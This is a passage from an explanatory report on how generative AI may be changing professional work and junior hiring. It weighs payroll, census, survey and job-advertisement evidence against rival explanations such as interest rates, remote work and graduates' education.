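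Checking AI output can still be skilled work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that the value of a research overview from Claude depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. An Anthropic security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see the problem.

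Connecting AI to the rest of a firm's work is more plausibly new work. One Anthropic team used to write short texts for the company's website. When AI took that over in spring 2026, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it, although those businesses are Anthropic's customers. Some of this work may not last either, because employees are already using agents to supervise other agents.

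### An analyst's week

These changes can add up for the hypothetical financial analyst from the exposure table, who spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks. Suppose AI cuts drafting time by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and an agent extracts figures from company filings. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Hours per week | Before AI | Same output with AI | After using the spare time |
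|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting market commentary | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Extracting figures from filings | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking the extracted figures | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Maintaining the agent's instructions and data | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Updating the forecasting model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Meeting clients | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Testing extra scenarios for clients | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **32** | **40** |

AI saves 13 hours on drafting and extraction, but checking and maintenance add five, leaving a net saving of eight hours, or 20% of the week. If checking took eight hours instead of three because the analyst had to compare every figure with the original filing, the net saving would fall to three hours.

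In the last column, the analyst has the same title and hours but spends a quarter of the week on tasks that did not exist before. Only the five hours of scenario testing give clients something new. If clients value the testing, the firm has a reason to keep the analyst's hours; otherwise, it could produce the original output with four analysts instead of five.

### What job advertisements show

If jobs are changing in this way, employers should describe them differently. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for this change in US job advertisements posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They sampled 9.4 million advertisements from more than 188 million collected by the data company Lightcast. One language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each advertisement, and another rated each task E0, E1 or E2 on a rubric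 based on Eloundou and colleagues'. Tasks that called for specialised skills counted double.

Wang and colleagues gave each advertisement its own exposure score, so two advertisements for the same occupation could score differently. They then grouped the advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs (reallocation) or because they ask for fewer exposed tasks in the same kind of job (redesign).

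Suppose a firm places half its advertisements for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half for client advisers, with an exposure of 0.3. The average is 0.45. Later, analysts make up only 40% of the advertisements and their exposure has dropped to 0.5, while the advisers' is unchanged. The new average is 0.38, a fall of 0.07, which splits into three parts:

- Reallocation: −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03, the change in each job's share of advertisements times its old exposure.
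- Redesign: 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05, the analysts' old share times the change in their exposure.
- Interaction: −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01, because the job that changed also became a smaller part of the total.

In the real data, average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, reallocation accounted for 52% of the decline, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction between them for 8.5%. Redesign became more important over time, and studies that give each occupation a fixed score would miss it completely. Reallocation made up 71% of the change among senior jobs, while the change among junior jobs was split more evenly across the three components.

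A fall in exposure may mean that employers are using more AI. If an agent took over the extraction, the analyst's firm might replace "extracting figures" with "checking figures" in its next advertisement. If the model rated checking as E0, the job's score would then drop from 0.50 to 0.375. A fall may also mean that employers want more of the work AI cannot do, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Reallocation is especially hard to attribute to AI. Job advertisements peaked in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and highly exposed industries such as finance and information are also sensitive to interest rates. Redesign is more informative because it is measured by comparing jobs in the same occupation, industry and seniority group, though the mix of firms hiring may have changed. Employers may also have started using AI to write advertisements, which could change the tasks listed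 without changing the job. The data end in June 2025, before agents had spread much beyond programming.

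## Are employers hiring fewer young professionals?

In the United States, payroll data, government employment records and a household survey all suggest that fewer young people have started work in AI-exposed jobs since late 2022, but estimates of the drop vary widely. These sources also cover everyone in exposed work, including receptionists and bank tellers, so they are an imperfect guide to the professions.

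### The ADP payroll study

The most detailed figures come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They kept only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 (a balanced panel). Otherwise, a large company that switched to another payroll provider would look like thousands of lost jobs.

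ADP sorts its clients' jobs into more than 7,000 standard titles and matches each title to an official occupation code. The researchers then ranked the occupations by GPT-4's version of β and divided them into fifths. The fifths contain about the same number of occupations but different numbers of workers. The shares below come from a dashboard where the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the study every month.

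| Fifth of occupations | Share of jobs, November 2022 | Some of the largest occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed | 6.4% | Warehouse labourers, cleaners, home health aides |
| Second | 13.7% | Nursing assistants, cooks, security guards |
| Third | 13.9% | Registered nurses, retail salespeople, schoolteachers |
| Fourth | 27.7% | Lawyers, financial analysts, marketing managers |
| Most exposed | 38.3% | Accountants, software developers, customer service representatives |

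Total employment in the panel rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three, which produces the 19% shortfall calculated earlier.

The 19% is easy to misread as the share of young people who have lost work. The two most exposed fifths provided about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the change in its total employment was

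0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%.

Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, though the graduates who did not get analyst jobs may not be the people who filled the new jobs in kitchens and hospitals. The age group also held only 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample, so a 21-point gap in 57% of those jobs comes to about 0.9% of all employment, which is hard to see in the total.

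Employment grew in every older age group, with the largest increase (11%) among workers aged 35 to 40. It also depended little on exposure to AI in these groups. The next table compares growth in the most and least exposed fifths, using a smaller panel of firms with records from January 2018 onward.

| Age | Growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed, percentage points |
|---|---|
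| 22–25 | −18 |
| 26–30 | −5 |
| 31–34 | −1 |
| 35–40 | 0 |
| 41–49 | +3 |
| 50 and over | −1 |

Only the gap for the youngest group is statistically significant. But in the larger panel that starts in 2021, the 7-point gap for workers aged 26 to 30 is also significant, so the weakness may extend into the late twenties.

The decline is spread across many occupations and regions. Young people's employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but only about 30% of the most exposed. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it fell in every region, by between about 7% in the South and 21% in the West.

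The pattern is less clear for professionals. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, but it did not fall much more in the occupations more exposed to AI than in the less exposed ones. Young graduates may therefore face a weak job market across the professions, not only in those most exposed to AI.

The shortfall has grown since the researchers first reported it, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The dashboard, last updated in October 2026, suggests that it may now be growing more slowly. Since November 2022, young men's annual employment growth has been 5.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, but over the past year the difference was 4.2 points. For young women, the difference shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8 because their employment in the least exposed fifth began to fall too. Their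 employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 5.4% over the year, faster than before. The least exposed fifth is small, so one year's change there may not mean much.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment in a group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. To tell these apart, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a firm's payroll included someone who had not been on it the month before, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it. They then divided each twelve-month total by the group's headcount a year earlier.

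Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages and at all levels of AI exposure. A wave of dismissals would have raised separations in exposed jobs, but among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of jobs as in the least exposed fifth. Hiring rates for the two groups, however, diverged after 2022.

Suppose a firm has 100 young analysts, and in a normal year 40 leave and it hires 40. The next year 35 leave and it hires 30. The firm now has 95 young analysts, even though fewer left than usual and it may not have dismissed anyone. The reduction hurts the ten people it would otherwise have hired, but records of job losses don't include them.

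A group of workers aged 22 to 25 also shrinks when its members turn 26 or move into an occupation with a different exposure score. The researchers measured both and found that neither had changed enough to matter.

However, when fewer people quit, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the drop in hiring may reflect workers staying in their jobs. A general hiring slowdown also hurts young people most, because they have no job to stay in. It could hurt them more in exposed occupations, which often require a degree and so hire more of their workers at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations where few workers have degrees.

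### Why the headline figure changed

The first version of the study, in August 2025, put the relative decline at 13%. In November Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised it to 16%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the present 19%, because both were regression estimates that compared occupations within the same firm at the same time. If a bank froze all its hiring, for instance, the freeze would not count as an effect of exposure. The 19% makes no such adjustment.

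The authors say they now prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. The regression had also become less reliable. For the latest version, they improved the matching of job codes to exposure scores and filled in many missing codes. With the original rules for including firms, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was then about 5%, less than half what they had first reported, and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth was about 12%, close to the original. With looser rules that admitted more firms, the estimates were 7% and 11%, both significant.

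Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this instability raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it extends beyond ADP's clients. The within-firm estimates use different samples and comparisons from the 19% estimate, so they are not directly comparable with it. But they are all lower, which suggests that some of the shortfall arose because young people in exposed occupations tended to work for firms that were hiring fewer people of every kind.

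### Government employment records

*You're (not) Hired*, by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, reports a similar result using government administrative data that link workers to their employers, rather than data from ADP's clients. Tucker treated each industry in each state as a separate group, such as accounting firms in Ohio, and ranked the groups by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

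Tucker found that hiring of young people dropped immediately after the release, and that this drop accounts for most of the fall in employment. Employers also hired fewer young people to replace workers who had left. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but higher exposure went with fewer young hires in most of the economy.

By early 2025 the hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered, which *You're (not) Hired* attributes to a fall in the number of young workers employed. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers, 40% of whom leave each year, and employers cut annual hires from 40 to 32. The hiring rate drops from 40% to 32%, and the workforce shrinks. Once it reaches 80, the 32 people who leave each year match the 32 hires, and the hiring rate is back at 40%, even though employers are still hiring a fifth fewer young people than before.

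Tucker's 12% is close to the ADP shortfall of 15% in July 2025, roughly when his ten quarters end. His figure should be the lower one, because grouping by industry puts a law firm's cleaners in the same category as its lawyers, which dilutes any effect on exposed occupations. The speed of the drop is harder to explain, because few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release. Tucker also found some evidence that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

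### People who never get in

Payroll records show when people join a firm, but not what they were doing before. The Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey, can show this because it follows the same people for several months. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the CPS and divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure. The share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

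The change was among people coming from outside the workforce, such as new graduates. Atkinson and Yamco measured how often these entrants found a job in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. For young entrants, the rate of finding jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen by more than three percentage points since late 2023. The rate has held steady since ChatGPT's release only in the least exposed occupations. They found that past business cycles had not produced this pattern. Young people already working in the most exposed occupations did not become more likely to lose their jobs and become unemployed. Among the unemployed, the job-finding rate for the young, most exposed group moved in line with the rates for other groups.

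Young people who cannot find a first job in their field are easy to overlook in unemployment figures by occupation, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who worked in a café during college and cannot find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker.

Even so, the effect on total unemployment has been small. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so the 0.9-point decline in that group equals about 0.08% of the whole labour force. Atkinson and Yamco conclude that even if everyone missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 points.

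### Why payroll and survey data differ

The decline in the ADP data is much larger than in the best available survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual Census Bureau survey that runs only to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the ADP panel grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. In the ACS it grew 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The survey is therefore consistent with no gap, and it rules out a national gap as large as ADP's, provided its weights are sound.

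The ADP sample includes only full-time employees, but limiting the ACS to full-time employees makes almost no difference. The results by sector are more informative.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, ACS | Gap, ADP (points) | Gap, ACS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
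| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| **All sectors** | | | **−13.2** | **−1.9** |

In professional, information and financial services, which employ most programmers, lawyers and analysts, the ADP and ACS estimates are nearly the same. This is the best evidence that the decline among young professionals is not limited to ADP's clients, although the ACS interval for the sector is wide, from −35 to −7 points. The estimates differ most in education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows young people's employment growing by about 13% in the most exposed occupations and falling by about 12% in the least exposed.

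A larger share of young workers are in professional services in ADP's sample than in the country as a whole, but that explains only a little of the difference. Weighting the ADP gaps in the table by the ACS shares instead of ADP's own reduces the average gap only from about 13 points to 11, so most of the disagreement is within sectors.

Some of the difference between the ADP and ACS results comes from how the ACS weights its respondents. The Census Bureau weights each respondent by how many people they represent, and in 2024 it revised the population estimates behind the weights, mainly to improve its count of immigrants. The revision reduced the weights of young workers in the least exposed occupations more than those in the most exposed, which made growth in the least exposed jobs look weaker and the gap smaller. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages across these years instead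 of totals, but the ADP study's method requires totals. A simple count of full-time respondents, ignoring the weights, gives a gap of 4.2 points instead of 1.9, which still leaves about nine points of the difference unexplained.

The ADP sample has its own peculiarities:

- **Large firms.** Very few firms in the panel have fewer than ten employees. If young professionals are moving to small or new businesses, the study would record a loss where the economy has only had a reshuffle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to be lean and senior, so these firms at least are unlikely to have hired many of the missing graduates.
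- **Surviving firms.** A firm that closed or left ADP before June 2026 is not in the panel. Employment in the panel grew by 6.3%, twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls. The study finds a similar pattern for young workers when it includes firms that come and go, but it still cannot follow people to firms that use another payroll provider.
- **Imputed job codes.** Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. Where possible, the researchers filled the gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, failing that, the next one. With these codes, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12%. Without any imputed codes, it fell by 8%.

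The authors conclude that imputation does not drive their findings, and the direction is the same with or without it. But a change from 8% to 12% is not trivial. It may arise because the method can use a later job title to identify someone who was working in 2022, but nobody in the final month of data has a later title. This would tend to understate recent employment, but it would also affect less exposed occupations, so its effect on the gap is uncertain.

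The CPS, which the Dallas economists used, is more up to date than the ACS but much smaller. It covers about 60,000 households a month, which is enough to estimate the national unemployment rate. But between 2021 and 2026 it included only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. A random sample that contains 36 such people on average will often contain 30 or 42, so estimated employment can easily move by 17% when actual employment hasn't changed. Atkinson and Yamco reduced this noise by averaging over 12 months and using three broad groups of occupations. But a sharp fall in a few occupations may not show up in an average over a third of all occupations.

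None of these sources has all the data needed to establish the size of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every worker in the country, including their age and occupation. Until such data exist, the 19% is best read as a figure for larger, surviving firms that use ADP.

### Britain and the European Union

If employers elsewhere have also cut junior hiring, explanations specific to the United States, such as changes to tax law, become less convincing. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, applies a version of the ADP study's within-firm method to large firms in the United States and the European Union. Its data covers January 2021 to October 2025 and comes from online CVs and related sources collected by the data company Revelio Labs.

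Early-career employment fell after 2022 in both Europe and the United States, and it fell more in occupations more exposed to generative AI. The declines were similar in size in both places after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. In Europe the decline was more closely tied to entry-level positions, while in the United States it was concentrated in large, highly exposed groups of occupations.

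CVs are a weaker source than payroll records because people choose whether to post them and may take months to update them after changing jobs. Revelio also uses a model to estimate seniority, so "early career" here means a junior position, whatever the worker's age. Bagnoli and colleagues built an unusual exposure score from the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, and it agrees only moderately with β (a rank correlation of 0.58). If journalists write negatively about an occupation because its employers have stopped recruiting, the score will partly measure the outcome it is supposed to predict.

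Evidence from individual European countries is mixed. According to the literature review by Bagnoli and colleagues, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that employment in the United Kingdom fell mainly in junior positions and that firms had cut hiring. The same review describes a study of Finland's population records that found little difference in employment or wages between more and less exposed occupations during the two years after ChatGPT's release. Population records include small firms and people without online CVs, which is a reason to take the Finnish result seriously. But the study's data end before most of the recent widening in the American data.

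## Is AI the cause of the hiring decline?

AI has probably contributed to the decline in junior hiring, but nobody has established how much. Interest rates, a pandemic hiring boom, a change in US tax law, remote work and disrupted schooling all affected young professionals at about the same time. The boom and the tax change explain little of the decline, and interest rates probably explain less than half of it. Remote work and a weak graduate job market overall are much harder to rule out.

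Researchers can test a rival explanation by controlling for it. To test interest rates, they compare occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates but differ in their exposure to AI. If the gap in employment growth between more and less exposed occupations disappears, interest rates may have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran several such tests on workers aged 22 to 25, using ADP payroll records from firms observed since January 2018. The table shows employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth.

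| Control | Gap, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Feasibility of working from home | −17 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8 | −19 to +3 |

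A gap that survives a control is reassuring only if the control measures the right thing, and some of these measures are weak.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, and firms that aren't expanding hire fewer people.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of workers claiming benefits in 22 broad occupational groups. This share is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups with little exposure, such as construction. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 there has been none. Claims in the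 most exposed occupations rose from early 2022 but levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused the rise, its effect should have grown as more firms adopted it.

Frank and colleagues then tested how far interest rates could account for this. In one version of their model, the risk of claiming benefits in a fully exposed occupation, divided by the risk in an unexposed one, is

10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × *f*),

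where *f* is the Federal Reserve's interest rate in per cent. At a rate of zero the ratio is 0.34, so the exposed occupation's risk is 66% lower. At a rate of 5% the ratio is 0.81, and the risk is only 19% lower. Interest rates alone could therefore produce most of the narrowing.

When the researchers left this link between exposure and interest rates out of their model, they estimated a large rise in exposed occupations' risk after ChatGPT's release. When they put it back, the rise disappeared, and the terms for AI's effect after the release explained less than 0.1% of the variation in claims.

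However, the model barely separates the effect of interest rates from that of ChatGPT's release, because the interest rate was above 3% in only two months of the data before the release, October and November 2022. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the interest-rate result as causal. Their main claim is that researchers who date AI's effect to November 2022 will confuse it with the effect of rising interest rates.

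They also had a program search for dates when the level of claims shifted. It found a shift in April 2022 in all five exposure groups and none in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program had to leave at least 12 months between shifts and so could not have reported one in both months.

Benefit claims are also a poor measure of junior hiring. New graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits, and the ADP decline came from fewer hires, not more departures. Frank and colleagues therefore also used LinkedIn profiles to see how many of each graduating class started work in the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost identical paths. The classes of 2021 and 2022 started fewer of these jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage. This shortfall began before ChatGPT was released and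 changed little when it came out.

Other tests suggest that interest rates played a smaller role. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet had proposed interest rates as a possible explanation, and at their suggestion Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to rate changes before 2020. The gap barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. Construction and similar work is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI, so higher rates should, if anything, have hurt the comparison group more. But this measure of rate sensitivity mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

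In his analysis of government records, Tucker found that highly exposed industries are not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. He also found no evidence that such changes could explain how quickly hiring fell in the most exposed industries. *You're (not) Hired* estimates that unexpected rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, or about three percentage points of the 12% decline it reports.

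Interest rates have since stabilised and come down, while the ADP gap has kept widening. This weakens the case that higher rates caused the decline, but doesn't rule it out, because a single lasting cut in hiring can widen the gap for years. Suppose a firm hires 25 people aged 22 every year and each stays until 26, giving it 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it permanently cuts hiring to 20 a year, that number falls to 95 after one year and 90 after two, before levelling off at 80 after four. On these assumptions, a cut at the end of 2022 would still have been widening the gap in mid-2026. In practice people change jobs often, so the gap should stop widening sooner. Hiring would also have had to stay low after rates fell, and a lasting change such as remote work would explain that more easily.

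### Pandemic hiring and the US tax change

Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then found they had too many staff. Frank and colleagues point out that job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. If other employers of professionals also overhired, some of the decline in junior hiring would have happened without AI.

The ADP data show such a boom, but the decline that followed went further than a simple correction should have. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. By November 2022 it was back to its old level, and it has since fallen another 17 points.

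The 13-point rise is also an unreliable measure of over-hiring. It peaked during the first lockdowns, when restaurants and other face-to-face businesses were closed, so part of it probably reflects a slump in the comparison occupations rather than a boom in the exposed ones.

Over-hiring during the boom doesn't seem to have filled exposed occupations with workers who now leave less room for new recruits. Most people hired then would now be in their late twenties, so if they had kept their jobs, exposed occupations should have unusually many workers of that age. But employment of workers aged 26 to 30 has grown no faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

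The decline also extends beyond technology. In the larger ADP panel, which starts in 2021, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 is 19 points. It remains 19 points when computer occupations are excluded and falls to 17 when technology firms are excluded.

The tax change also took effect in 2022. Before then, US firms could deduct the cost of research, including software developers' salaries, from their taxable income in the year they paid it. The new rule made them spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent.

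This may well have discouraged firms from hiring American programmers, but Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. It cannot explain much of the wider decline, which persists when technology firms are excluded and also appears outside the United States. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the junior share of hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

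### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains the hiring decline better than AI does. New graduates are often not very useful at first, and firms hire them partly for the work they will be able to do later. They learn by watching experienced colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder when everyone is at home. In a study of software engineers at a large company, Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18% more feedback, and that younger engineers benefited most. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), adds that senior engineers in that study wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring.

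Lambert and Schindler formalise this in a model. In simplified notation, the value of a junior employee to the firm is

*V* = (*s* + *λS*) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*).

Here *s* is what the junior contributes each year, minus their pay and the cost of supervising them. *S* is the value of a senior employee, *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *δ* is the rate at which they leave, and *r* is the interest rate.

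Suppose *S* is $100,000, *s* is $2,000, *λ* is 0.25, *δ* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.05. The value of a junior, *V*, is then 27,000 / 0.5 = $54,000. If remote work slows learning so that *λ* falls to 0.20, and supervision costs an extra $2,000 a year, *V* drops to 20,000 / 0.45 ≈ $44,400. If juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the junior share of hires in the model is *V* / (*V* + *S*), which falls from 35% to 31%.

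Remote work also makes it easier to hire experienced people who live elsewhere, which gives firms less reason to train their own. According to Deming, fewer than 4% of US workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, while more than 12% of new hires do today.

To test the idea, Lambert and Schindler gathered records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the four countries between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day. They used Eloundou and colleagues' scores for exposure to AI. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of hires after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure.

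| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

AI and remote work each appear to reduce junior hiring when their effects are estimated separately. When the model includes both, most of AI's apparent effect disappears, while the remote-work effect barely changes. Lambert and Schindler estimate that by 2025, hiring of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior workers by about five percentage points relative to hiring of carpenters, whose work is much harder to do from home.

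The difficulty is that the same occupations tend to be exposed to both. Programmers, accountants and management consultants rank near the top for remote work and for AI, while electricians and cleaners rank near the bottom. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, including both scores multiplies the variance of each estimate by

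1 / (1 − 0.77²) ≈ 2.5.

If the variance rises by a factor of 2.5, the margins of error become about 1.6 times as wide, because they grow with the square root of the variance. Lambert and Schindler calculate that the variance rose by a factor of at most 2.4 in their data.

Wider margins do not explain why the AI estimate shrank by more than two-thirds. It shrank because an estimate for AI alone also picks up part of any effect of remote work. With both scores in standard deviations, the separate AI estimate should be roughly the joint AI estimate plus the correlation times the joint remote-work estimate:

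−0.41 + 0.77 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.50.

This is fairly close to the −1.34 in the table. The two differ because 0.77 is a rank correlation and doesn't account for how many people are hired in each occupation.

The joint estimates depend on occupations that score high on either AI exposure or suitability for remote work, but lower on the other. Lawyers and financial managers can often work from home but are less exposed to AI than many office workers. Bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but mostly have to work on site. Programmers and accountants score high on both measures, so their hiring provides little evidence about which cause matters more. The conclusion for all the professions therefore depends heavily on comparing occupations such as lawyers and receptionists.

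Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP data and got the opposite result. By 2025, when the analysis included both AI exposure and remote-work exposure, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a 1.5-point fall in the junior share of hires, and remote-work exposure with a 0.6-point rise. The two teams used different data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used Revelio Labs' estimates of seniority. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

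The ADP result has problems too. It implies that remote work increased junior hiring, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on mentoring. The AI estimate was also about 0.6 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, before generative AI or the pandemic could have had any effect. That difference is about as large as the estimated fall between 2019 and 2022.

Lambert and Schindler provide some more direct evidence by comparing firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that did not but had similar exposure to both remote work and AI. At the firms that advertised remote jobs, the junior share of hires and the share of advertisements asking for three years' experience or less each fell by roughly one percentage point more. This comparison does not rely on occupation scores alone. But firms choose whether to offer remote work, and those that do may differ in other ways. The study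 also had no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted AI.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, believes that remote work harms young employees but finds this study unpersuasive. He objects that it measures remote work only indirectly, and AI use even less well (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What if remote work … is the real Gen Z hiring nightmare?*).

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais also estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates since 2019. Lambert and Schindler cite this estimate to support their own result. But it covers unemployment among graduates in general, and part of the rise came before generative AI was widely used, so the 64% figure can't be applied to the ADP shortfall.

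### Education

Education is the only control that greatly reduces the ADP gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. In the larger panel, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' job prospects. Those who entered the job market after 2020 had spent part of their education in lockdown, and employers may have found them less prepared. The occupations most exposed to AI also tend to employ graduates, so a problem affecting all graduates would look like an effect of AI. If so, education is a confounder, and 9 points is the better estimate.

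Alternatively, AI may affect graduate occupations more because it is especially good at using codified knowledge, the kind that people write down and teach in courses. If AI had cut young people's employment by 20% in every graduate occupation and had no effect on other occupations, comparing graduate occupations only with one another would show no gap, even though AI had caused the entire loss. If AI does work this way, controlling for education removes part of its effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

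It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right. Among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35% of workers with a degree. Researchers therefore can't compare highly exposed graduate jobs with graduate jobs that are barely exposed.

The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to the age of 30. Problems specific to university graduates can't explain that, so it is some evidence that AI is a cause. But many of the exposed jobs in this group are clerical, and greater AI exposure made little difference in occupations where most workers have degrees. The link between AI exposure and lost jobs is therefore clearer for receptionists than for analysts or lawyers.

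Frank and colleagues favour the explanation that the graduate job market has weakened as a whole. The recent graduating classes that got fewer AI-exposed jobs also got fewer well-paid ones, and the pattern was, if anything, clearer by salary than by AI exposure.

They also used three million course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework had shorter job searches, although they should have found it harder to get work if AI had made their knowledge less valuable. The difference is tiny, at about 2% of a standard deviation in search time for each standard deviation of coursework. Students also choose their own subjects, and those who chose subjects covering these tasks may differ in other ways that help them find jobs.

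### Evidence that points to AI

Some patterns in the ADP data fit AI better than the alternatives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline was linked to using Claude to automate tasks, but not to using it to assist with them. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would spare occupations where people use AI as an assistant. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 points less for each additional standard deviation of automating use in their occupation, compared with about 4 points less for those aged 26 to 30 and almost no difference for those over 40.

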